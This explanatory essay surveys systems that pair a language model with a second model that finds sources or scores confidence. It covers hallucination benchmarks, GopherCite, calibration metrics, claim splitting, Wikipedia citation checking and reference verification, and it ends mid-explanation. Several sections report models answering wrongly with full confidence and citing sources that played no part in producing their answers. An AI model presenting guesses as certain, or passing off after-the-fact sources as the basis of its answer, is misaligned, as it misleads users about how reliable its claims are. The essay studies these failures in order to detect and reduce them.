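# Pairing a language model with a second model that finds sources or estimates confidence

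## The proposal and the terms it needs

A large language model writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and it can then answer questions on most subjects in fluent prose. Some of its answers contain false or unsupported statements, which people in the field call hallucinations. They are hard to catch because the model states a wrong date, for example, in the same even tone as a right one.

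One proposed remedy is to add a second model that checks the first. The first model, called the generator, writes the answer. The second may be separate software or the same model called again with different instructions. It can either look for evidence, linking each claim in the answer to a passage in a reliable source, or, without looking anything up, output a confidence value, which is the estimated probability that the claim is right.

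Take an invented case. Someone asks about a bridge, and the generator writes: "The bridge opened in 1932 to a design by Reyes. It carries 40,000 vehicles a day and closed for repairs in 2019." If a claim is one statement that a person could check by itself, the answer holds four:

- C1: the bridge opened in 1932.
- C2: Reyes designed it.
- C3: it carries 40,000 vehicles a day.
- C4: it closed for repairs in 2019.

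An evidence-finding system would return this answer with passages attached, perhaps a page of local history for C1 and a traffic survey for C3, and a gap wherever it found nothing. A citation mapper links the passages to the claims, and a support checker then judges whether each passage supports its claim. A confidence model would put a number between 0 and 1 beside each claim. A reader can open a passage and disagree with it, but can't do that with a score of 0.7 alone. However, the confidence model can still give an estimate for claims that no findable document discusses.

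### Why not rely on the generator

The reason to add a second model is that generators often answer when they should decline. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures this. It originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A right answer raises a model's score, a wrong answer lowers it, and declining carries no penalty. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets zero.

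Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model always scores better on average by guessing than by declining to answer. Suppose a test counts only right answers, and a model has a 10% chance of guessing one question correctly. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average, and declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, a guess with chance *p* of success earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average, so guessing beats declining only when *p* is above one half. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *AA-Omniscience* that benchmarks must measure calibration and abstention as well as correctness.

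The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The name can be misread as the share of all responses that are wrong. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a hallucination rate of 30/40, or 75%, although only 30% of its responses are wrong.

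In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 46. If the net score is the share right minus the share wrong, about 22% of its responses are wrong. The most accurate model on this test would therefore still give a wrong answer to about 69% of the questions it doesn't get right.

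Scores have improved. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. Soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, four of 40 models had a positive score, and the highest score was 13. The highest score on the harder v1.1 set is now 54. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was four points higher.

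The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates do not carry over to everyday use. A model can also easily get a low rate by declining to answer. For example, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older question set, at 1%. The benchmark records whether a model answers, not how sure it sounds.

The spread between 4% and 69% suggests that developers may be able to train a generator to decline more often, but I think this would only partly remove the need for a second model. The generator would give fewer wrong answers without marking the ones that remain, so someone reading about the bridge still could not tell whether C2 is one of them.

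### GopherCite

The idea comes easily to people who use these models. On a developers' forum, one user asked whether a reasoning module could be added to the generator to check every statement, or at least make the system admit that it did not know. The user did not explain how such a module would work. By 2022, a group mostly at DeepMind had built a system that did part of this.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, called their system GopherCite. Its generator was a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The system worked as follows:

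1. It sent the user's question, unchanged, to Google Search and took the top results.
2. The generator read the documents in turn and wrote many candidate answers, up to 64, each consisting of a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it.
3. A second model with 7 billion parameters scored every candidate.
4. The system showed the candidate with the highest score, or replied "I don't know" if even that score fell below a set threshold.

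The quotations were always exact because the software allowed the generator to produce only text from the retrieved document when it wrote the quotation part of its answer. Without this constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly around 75% of the time after a short round of training on good examples.

The second model was a reward model, which learns to predict which of two responses people will prefer. To produce its training data, paid raters who had shown good agreement with the researchers' own judgements compared 33,242 pairs of answers. They also recorded whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether it was supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The reward model learned to predict both which answer the raters preferred and whether they judged an answer to be both supported and plausible. Like the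 raters, it saw the quotation but not the rest of the document. This kept the comparison fair, but neither the model nor the raters could notice when the surrounding text contradicted the quoted sentence.

On 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, raters found the generator's first answer supported and plausible 50.4% of the time. When the reward model chose among 64 answers from the same generator, that rose to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for reference answers and evidence provided by people. On 121 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, the generator's first answer passed 36.4% of the time and the reward model's choice from 64 passed 57.9%. The researchers then trained the generator further against the reward model's score, and the reward model's choice from 16 of the new version's answers passed 66.9% of the time. The samples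 are small, and most of these figures have margins of error of six to eight points either way, but choosing among 64 answers improved the results by far more than that.

Cobbe and colleagues had obtained a similar benefit a year earlier with trained verifiers that ranked solutions to school mathematics problems. GopherCite's contribution was to combine ranking with quotation and the option to decline. The share of questions a system answers instead of abstaining is called its coverage. At 70% coverage, the share of GopherCite's answers that were supported and plausible rose above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

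Menick and colleagues also tried declining to answer when the generator had assigned its answer a low probability, which takes less compute. The reward model did better. This result is more useful evidence for the proposal than the headline scores, because it compares a second model with the generator's own signal on the same task.

GopherCite does not fully match either form of the proposal. The generator found its own quotations, so the second model, a reward model, was not a citation mapper. Its score reflected human preference rather than the probability that an answer was right, but it ranked answers well enough for choosing which to show.

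### Existence, support and truth

The same paper gives a reason not to treat a citation as proof. Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible. Other raters saw the same answers without the quotations, beside the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. Plain Gopher, which gave no quotations, had scored 21.2% on that measure.

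In some of the failures, the system supplied a genuine quotation that loosely supports its answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*.

The task itself causes part of the problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page to say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the true answer and plenty for the false one. Where a debunking article does exist, as for the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, the system found it and answered correctly.

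A reader who sees a citation can therefore ask three separate questions about it, and they call for different kinds of work.

A generator can invent a title, an author or a quotation. Software can check almost mechanically whether a source exists and contains the quoted words, by fetching the document and comparing strings. GopherCite's constraint ensured in advance that quotations matched their sources.

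*Does the source support the claim?* A passage supports a claim if the claim follows from it. Suppose the citation for C2 leads to a real page which reports that Reyes inspected the bridge during construction. The page doesn't support the claim, because nothing in it indicates that Reyes designed the bridge. A person or a support checker has to read the page to determine this.

*Is the claim true?* Suppose a tourist website gives 40,000 vehicles a day, but the highway authority's counters show 28,000. C3 is then false, even though a real source fully supports it. A missing or bad citation is also not evidence on its own that a claim is false, since Reyes may well have designed the bridge even though the page about the inspection doesn't show it.

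Finding sources shows whether a claim is true only to the extent that the sources are reliable. Menick and colleagues did not screen their sources, and they doubted that a list of approved sites would be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. They also noted that selective quotations can mislead. For example, one study can look convincing to a reader who hasn't heard of the failed attempts to repeat it. Some true claims also have no short passage that supports them. To support the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to check every president's occupation.

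A confidence model estimates whether a claim is true without addressing the other two questions. It needs no document, so the missing page about Red Bull doesn't prevent it from giving an estimate. But the model is useful only if its scores reflect how likely claims are to be true.

### Confidence put into words

A confidence value is meaningful only if it is at least calibrated, which means that it matches how often claims with that score are right. For example, about 80% of claims scored 0.8 should be right. An online essay written after the release of GPT-4 proposed using a well-calibrated model to change how the generator phrases its answers. The proposal is based on the observation that language models can be quite well calibrated after pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. They then seem to lose that calibration during instruction tuning, the later stage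 that teaches them to follow requests, as OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had shown.

The essay's explanation is that instruction tuning pushes a model towards definite answers. In pretraining, a guess that resembles the right answer still earns some credit. In instruction tuning the model has to commit itself. The proposed repair uses two helpers, a "teacher" (another, fully trained language model) and the generator's own earlier self:

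1. The generator answers a question.
2. The teacher picks out the factual statements and turns each into a question of its own.
3. The pretrained version of the generator, from before instruction tuning, gives a confidence value for each statement.
4. The teacher rewrites the answer so that its wording reflects those values.
5. The generator trains on the rewritten answers.

In the bridge answer, the teacher would turn C2 into "Who designed the bridge?" If the pretrained model then gave "Reyes" a confidence of 0.7, the new text might read "I believe Reyes designed it", while C1, with a higher confidence, could stay unchanged. After enough training, the generator should hedge in the right places without a second model running when a user asks a question. The author also hoped that a model that expresses degrees of belief might weigh a user's correction as evidence instead of giving in to whatever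 the user says.

Training can make a model's wording reflect how little it has learned, but the essay acknowledges that the plan does not supply missing knowledge. Suppose a model gives the circumference of Mars as 19,000 miles when the correct figure is about 13,000. It may have learned in pretraining only that the number lies between 10,000 and 20,000. Correcting that answer would not help with the next question, about Jupiter.

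The author had tested none of this, and said that nobody can know whether an idea in deep learning works before trying it. The author also raised many doubts. A model might have to commit to a line of reasoning to get right answers, in which case hedging would make it worse at hard problems. Bad calibration might have a cause other than pressure to be definite. It is difficult to isolate statements that depend on their context, and to write hedged prose that anyone would want to read (the author struggled to do it even for a single illustration). Calibrated wording might have little to do with hallucination. Customers who are used to search engines might dislike an assistant that will not commit.

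Another difficulty, and I think the most serious, is that the pretrained model learned from the same text as the generator. If a wrong opening date for the bridge appears throughout that text, both versions will have learned it, and the confidence value for C1 will be high. The same weakness affects any score a model gives its own work, including P(True), the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. Such a score can reveal where a model is unsure, but it is much less likely to reveal confident mistakes.

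### Three ways to grade a score

Calibration is also only one of the things a user needs from a confidence value. Suppose a confidence model scores ten answers. It gives 0.9 to five, of which three are right, and 0.6 to the other five, of which three are also right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the bins' gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. Here the answers at 0.9 form one bin, with an accuracy of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3. The answers at 0.6 form another, with a gap of zero.

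ECE = (5/10) × 0.3 + (5/10) × 0 = 0.15

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all answers. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. A right answer with a stated probability of 0.9 scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. At 0.6, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36.

Brier = (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.285

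AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. In six pairs the right answer has 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, in another six the scores are reversed, and in the remaining twelve they are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5.

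AUROC = (6 + 12 × ½) / 24 = 0.5

Answers scored 0.9 are as likely to be right as answers scored 0.6, so using the scores to pick out the right answers works no better than chance.

If the confidence model instead gives 0.6 to all ten answers, ECE falls to zero, because six of the ten are right and stated confidence matches accuracy exactly. The Brier score improves to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so the score can't help anyone decide which of the ten answers to trust, even though it is perfectly calibrated by the usual test.

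In the opposite case, suppose another model gives 0.9 to the six right answers and 0.8 to the four wrong ones. Its numbers are far too high for the wrong answers, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

| Scores for the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five, three right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
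| 0.9 for the six right, 0.8 for the four wrong | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1 |

The flat score of 0.6 does better on both ECE and the Brier score than the model that gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8. The second model is still more useful, because a system could show only the answers scored above 0.85 and make no mistakes on these ten. If the pattern holds on new answers, that model's calibration is also easy to fix by reading 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0. Relabelling can't make the flat score distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it gives them all the same number.

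## Splitting an answer into claims and finding a source for each

Each of these measures scores separate items, so something must first divide an answer into them. A citation mapper depends on that division even more, because a page that gives the bridge's opening date may never mention its designer. A typical pipeline works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that contain something checkable.
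2. It replaces pronouns and vague phrases with the things they refer to.
3. It splits each sentence into claims.
4. It writes a search query for each claim.
5. A search engine retrieves documents.
6. Another program chooses the passage in those documents that bears most closely on the claim.

A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. For example, if "It carries 40,000 vehicles a day" goes to the search engine unchanged, the query doesn't name the bridge. In *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of this kind and examined 30 of its wrong verdicts. They traced eight to badly formed claims, 16 to retrieval and six to the model's judgement of the evidence. The sample is small, but most of the errors arose before the model judged the evidence.

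### Atomic facts

Much of the work on splitting builds on a measure of factual accuracy that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced for long answers. They divided each answer into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information, and checked each against a chosen knowledge source. An answer's score is the share of its facts that the source supports:

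score = (atomic facts the source supports) / (all atomic facts in the answer)

A model's FActScore is the average fraction of supported claims across the questions it answers. If the source supports C1 and C3 but not C2 and C4, the bridge answer scores 2/4, or 0.5. An answer consisting only of "The bridge opened in 1932" would score 1. The measure does not penalize omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledged, so a model can raise its score by writing less or declining more often.

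*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact counts equally, and information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. A single encyclopaedia might nearly meet the last condition, but the open web doesn't, since several pages can repeat one wrong figure.

It is also unclear where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. It divides naturally into one claim for each state, but it could be split further, down to "California exists". They left atomicity out of their criteria for a good claim, partly because earlier studies had found that finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking.

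### Claimify

A simple instruction to split a text often produces bad claims. Microsoft's *Claimify*, a blog post about Metropolitansky and Larson's work, gives an example in which GPT-4o wrote an overview of emerging markets and a short prompt split it into 30 claims. The overview said the United Nations had found that contaminated water made many people ill in Derna, Libya. The prompt turned this into two claims. One was that the UN found contaminated water, which changes the finding. The other was that the water made people ill, which leaves out that this was the UN's finding. Several other claims were opinions about what governments should do, which no source could confirm.

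Metropolitansky and Larson designed Claimify to avoid such errors. It takes a question and its answer, and works in four stages.

*Sentences and context.* Software splits the answer into sentences and attaches some of the neighbouring text to each.

In the selection step, a language model discards any sentence with nothing checkable in it. If a sentence mixes fact and opinion, the model rewrites it to keep only the factual part.

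In the disambiguation step, the model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. It resolves the ambiguity if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. The three models that Metropolitansky and Larson tried dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences at this step.

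To decompose an answer, the model writes claims that each make sense alone and puts anything it inferred in brackets. For example, the second half of the second sentence in the bridge answer would become "[The bridge] closed for repairs in 2019."

The brackets are useful because the splitter can add errors. The overview also contained a vague sentence saying that Afghanistan and Sudan had faced challenges similar to Libya's. Claimify produced six claims from it, including that Sudan has experienced challenges related to contaminated water, which the original sentence doesn't clearly imply. If a search refuted that claim, the system would attribute the splitter's error to the generator.

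Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, comparing it with three other splitters called VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. They first checked whether each claim followed from the original text, then measured how much of the checkable content the claims captured. (They call this coverage, a term also used for the share of questions a system answers.) In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", for example, the two numbers are checkable but "iconic" is not. A splitter that returned "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" would lose both numbers and keep the opinion. It would still pass a cruder test of whether it had identified the sentence as factual.

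When measuring loss of context, they treated a missing detail as important only if it changed the result of a fact-check. Suppose John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, and the splitter writes "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find him opposing regulation of something else and wrongly mark the claim as false. So they had a language model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. They then used a search engine to look for evidence on both versions and prompted a model to judge each version against its own evidence. A claim generally passed if both versions got the same verdict. It failed if the evidence found for the short version supported that version but not the longer one. For example, a sentence about Miller as the architect of an immigration policy might become "Miller has been described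 as an architect". A page about a different Miller, who designs buildings, would support that claim but not the version with context.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements left out | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
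| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore rarely includes an opinion among its claims but misses almost half of the checkable content. DnD captures the most checkable content but also includes most of the opinions. Claimify does well on both measures. However, all four splitters ran on GPT-4o, which also graded their output. The two researchers checked samples of the grading by hand and mostly agreed with it.

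The methods differ by only about two points on the context test, which used Google Search here. Even with Claimify, restoring the missing context changed the verdict on 11.5% of claims, so those verdicts depended on how the splitter had worded the claim.

Most of Claimify's advantage came from the selection stage. Metropolitansky and Larson measured how well each version separated checkable from uncheckable elements, using an F1 score averaged over the two kinds of element. F1 combines precision (the share of picked items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that are picked). Removing selection lowered the score from 83.7 to 54.4, while removing disambiguation lowered it to 75.9. Neither change made a significant difference on the context test.

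Claimify also has trouble with claims that omit a date. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, so the disambiguation stage may let it through, although nobody can check it without knowing the period. C3, "The bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day", has the same defect because it goes to the search engine without a year.

### Accuracy lost by splitting

Dividing a claim into its grammatical parts is riskier than dividing a paragraph into claims. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had three small open models break claims from four fact-checking datasets into slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence for each slot separately. On FEVER, a collection of short claims that one passage can usually settle, the accuracy of Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 88.7% when it judged claims whole to 61.1% when it split them, a drop of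 27.6 points. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B lost 23.6 points.

Suppose, for example, that Reyes designed only the approach roads to the bridge, according to the page found for C2. A model that checks each slot separately would still match Reyes to "who", designing to "what" and the bridge to "where", even though the page doesn't support the claim that Reyes designed the bridge.

Dey and Collomosse's fix, SIFT, keeps the slots and adds a final check. The model copies the exact words that bear on each slot and reaches a provisional verdict. It then returns to the evidence to check whether any of the copied text supports or contradicts the whole claim, and revises the verdict if necessary. For C2, it would have to compare "only the approach roads" with the full claim.

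Slots lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and SIFT recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across those 10. With SIFT, Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER rose to 78.7%, still ten points below its accuracy without slots.

In return, SIFT often gives a better justification for the verdict. Dey and Collomosse checked the evidence behind every "supported" verdict using natural language inference (NLI), which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. When Meta's Llama3.1-8B judged whole FEVER claims, it was right 81.7% of the time, but only 47.8% of its "supported" verdicts cited text that entailed the claim. With SIFT, its accuracy fell to 74.7%, while the share of "supported" verdicts with adequate evidence rose to 62.7%. A citation mapper has to show its evidence, so better evidence may be worth the lower accuracy.

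The slots caused most of the damage, rather than the splitting itself. When Dey and Collomosse used atomic claims instead, Gemma2-9B reached 93.3% on FEVER, better than with whole claims, and Qwen3-4B came within a point of its original result. But on a dataset of more complicated claims, atomic claims lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about five points. Boonsanong and colleagues found that their pipeline did much worse without claim splitting. This evidence suggests that a designer should split an answer into self-contained claims but no further, and give the support checker the original sentence with each claim.

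### From a claim to a passage

Boonsanong and colleagues' tool sends each rewritten claim to Google and downloads the top results. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, then finds the most relevant sentence on each page, and the tool keeps that sentence and a few on either side. On answers written by ChatGPT, the tool's F1 score for detecting errors was 0.84 with the best embedding model and 0.46 when it found passages with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, instead.

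Suppose a search of this kind returns the following for the bridge:

- C1: a local history page that gives 1932 as the opening year.
- C2: the page on which Reyes is the designer of the approach roads only.
- C3: a traffic survey that counted 40,000 vehicles a day, in 1998.
- C4: no passage.

C4 may be false, or the search may have failed. Search engines miss relevant documents, and many websites block automated visitors. Boonsanong and colleagues found both problems among their retrieval errors. The same steps can be tested on a larger scale with Wikipedia, because its articles already contain millions of claims with sources attached.

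*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a system built by a group mostly at Meta that flags weak Wikipedia citations and proposes better ones. SIDE searches a collection of 134 million web pages in two ways. One model, trained on the titles of pages that Wikipedia editors had cited, turns the text around a citation into a keyword query. Another represents that text as numbers and looks for passages with similar numbers. Keyword search found the cited page more often, but the two methods found different pages, so the researchers took 100 passages from each.

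A second model was then given each passage together with the claim and scored how well the passage supported it. Each document received the score of its best passage. Petroni and colleagues had trained this model to rank the page an editor had cited above other pages from the search. Some of those citations were bad, which was the reason for the project, but on average the editors' choices were still useful for training.

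When the cited page was certain to be in the collection, SIDE ranked it first almost half the time. Petroni and colleagues also mixed citations that editors had marked as failing verification with citations from Wikipedia's best articles. At a strict setting, SIDE caught only 15% of the failed citations, but about 90% of the citations it flagged had failed. Counting the parts of a web address also worked surprisingly well for finding bad citations, because many of them link to a newspaper's home page instead of an article.

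Crowd workers then compared SIDE's suggestions with the existing sources, without knowing which was which. For the 10% of existing citations that SIDE rated most likely to fail, they preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. However, the workers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Petroni and colleagues re-examined 136 citations in which the workers had seen no evidence, and confirmed that evidence was missing in only 41.3%. In another 30.2%, the source contained full evidence, in one passage or spread over several. The researchers also showed doubtful citations to 43 Wikipedia users, who made 106 judgements. The users chose SIDE's source 26% of the time and the existing one 16%, so the suggestions were an improvement but seldom good enough to insert without a human editor.

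The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is now exploring a narrower tool that checks citations editors have already added. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a thread on Phabricator, the foundation's public work tracker, describes a researcher's trial on 300 edits from December 2025. Eight had since disappeared, and 251 of the rest yielded both a claim and a web address. Only 192 of those addresses returned a page, and some of the pages were paywalls or abstracts. In all, almost half of the citations dropped out before a model could assess them.

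The researcher read the sources for the first 51 claims, all from editors with fewer than ten edits. About 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. The others were in foreign languages or wouldn't load. These figures don't describe Wikipedia as a whole. A volunteer's separate sample, which the researcher thought was more representative, had far fewer unsupported claims.

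Partial support is common because an ordinary sentence contains several facts. One new claim was that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label, when it joined A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four components in it, and the first 50 claims averaged 4.5. An editor would probably accept a source that confirmed the signing without stating that A&M was a major label. A checker that splits the sentence would report a missing component, and thousands of such reports could make the serious ones hard to find. In a trial on 37 claims, the ratings from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mostly matched the researcher's, but the model was less likely to rate a claim fully supported. It made five mistakes of this kind, two of them because the extracted text lacked the source's date.

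### Citing during writing or afterwards

GopherCite's generator wrote its quotation along with its claim, while SIDE starts from finished text. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for nearly every method. It measured the share of each dataset's reference citations that each method supplied, and a correctness score that also accounted for wrong citations.

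| Dataset | Citing during writing: references supplied | Correctness | Citing afterwards: references supplied | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER (short claims) | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

Adding citations after writing the answer supplied more of the references on every dataset, while citing during writing was much more correct only on FEVER. Two expert annotators who judged samples found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. At least one citation was invented or pointed outside the dataset's sources in 37% of answers cited afterwards and 41% of those cited during writing.

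Whether the model could retrieve documents had a bigger effect than when it cited them. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citing during writing from 27% to 77%. These results come mostly from one small model, so a stronger generator might narrow or reverse the gap. Still, they give some support to using a separate citation mapper.

A source found afterwards may have played no part in producing the claim. The generator wrote "1932" before the citation mapper searched for anything. It may have learned this from the local history page or a different page during training, or it may have guessed, and finding a matching source doesn't show which of these happened. Some methods instead look for the origin of a statement inside the generator. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes how these methods trace sources through the model's internal activity after it has written an answer, which requires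 a second round of processing.

Even when a model cites documents as it writes, its answer may not come from them. It can recall an answer from training and cite whichever document happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a missing control to an existing test and put the rate at about one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse.

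Faithfulness matters little to someone who only wants to know when the bridge opened, since a reliable page that gives 1932 is good evidence wherever the generator got the date. It does matter to a developer trying to find out why the generator makes mistakes. It should also affect the wording on screen, because a page found afterwards can accurately be called "a source that supports this", but saying the answer is "based on this source" may not be accurate.

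Searching after the answer is written can also bias the evidence. The query "bridge opened 1932" favours pages that contain 1932 and may miss a better page that gives 1931. The query "When did the bridge open?" is more likely to find contrary evidence.

### References that don't exist

A mapper that starts from retrieved pages has much less opportunity to invent a source than a generator that writes its own bibliography. The generator can also get a reference partly right, such as by giving a real title with the wrong authors.

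Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, built a system for checking references. It extracts the title, authors, year and identifiers from a reference and looks for the closest match in several indexes of scholarly work, including CrossRef and Semantic Scholar. If these return nothing suitable, it can search the web. A language model then compares the reference with the publication record and gives a score from 0 to 10, so it doesn't have to rely on recall to judge whether the paper exists.

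Two thresholds turn the score into a label. A reference that scores 7.25 or more is labeled an exact match. One that scores below 1.25 is a major hallucination, meaning no publication matches it, and anything in between is a minor hallucination, meaning the work is real but some details are wrong. Khajavi and colleagues chose these thresholds by trying every pair from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25 on 190 references, then kept them fixed for the test. If a genuine link leads to a paper with a very different title, a second model reviews the case.

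CiteCheck gave the right label to 88.9% of the 792 physics references in the test. The best result from simply asking a language model, with web search and worked examples, was 83.2%. Fabricated references were the easiest to catch, with an F1 score of 98.3, compared with 81.7 for real works with wrong details. Search also helped the simpler approach, raising the average F1 of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 68.7 to 81.2 when the model had no examples.

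Khajavi and colleagues built the test by instructing GPT-4o-mini to alter or replace real references in set ways. A generator's unprompted errors may be different. Physics is also a favourable field, since 85% of the original references led to one free archive of papers. The main evidence about the bridge might be a council report that no scholarly index lists, and a system like this could wrongly flag it as made up.

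### What makes a source reliable

A real document can still be a bad source. A 2026 online essay describes a test of whether fixed rules could tell good sources from bad ones without a language model. Each citation started with 100 points and could lose points for its age, for features of its web domain, for appearing on a list of problem sites, and for certain words in its content. The program accepted citations that stayed above a threshold and recorded every deduction, so a person could see why it made each decision.

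The paper reports two simulations, each with 100 random draws from a collection of citations. The first collection held 100 citations checked by hand, from government sites, universities, scientific journals and similar sources. The program accepted every citation drawn, with an average score of 96.59. The second collection held 50 verified citations and 50 fabricated or conspiratorial ones. About 48 of the draws were verified and 52 fabricated. The program rejected 19 of the fabricated citations and accepted the other 33, so about 41% of the citations it accepted were false.

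The first simulation shows very little, because a program that accepted everything would have done equally well. The second doesn't establish that the program never rejects a good source, because the author picked the good sources from the kinds of institution that the rules favour. A careful local historian's home-made website would have been a harder test. The author also supplied the fabricated entries, and noted that some rules targeted conspicuous misinformation and that the two groups differed in age. Hand-picked citations can't give an error rate for the web, but they can show that the rules run as intended and reveal particular gaps, such as the invented health claims that passed because they contained no suspicious words.

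Any fixed deduction for a source's age would wrongly lower the score of a newspaper from the week the bridge opened, which would be one of the best possible sources for C1. The 1998 survey's age makes it a bad source for C3, but only because traffic changes. So the system has to consider whether the thing claimed can change, as well as the source's date. If it can't find a newer count, it can at least change the claim to "carried 40,000 vehicles a day in 1998".

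Copied sources are harder to deal with. Boonsanong and colleagues sort web pages into types, such as news, blogs and government sites, and let the user exclude any type. They count every remaining piece of evidence equally, so a claim's credibility is the share of the evidence that supports it. Suppose five travel websites repeat the figure of 40,000 and the highway authority's latest count is 28,000. The claim of 40,000 scores 5/6, or 0.83, which the tool displays as high credibility.

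If all five websites took the figure from the 1998 survey, they amount to one source. Counting origins instead of pages gives one source for the claim and one against, a score of 0.5, which the tool would show as medium. Even medium is too high for a claim based on a survey that is decades out of date. To count origins, the system would have to detect that the five pages share wording or link to the same document, and copied pages often don't cite the original.

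## Scoring whether the source supports the claim

Once a citation mapper has found a passage for a claim, a support checker has to judge whether the claim follows from it. The usual tool is an NLI model, which learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and the claim together, so it can compare the words of one with the words of the other.
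2. It produces a raw score for each of the three labels.
3. A function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

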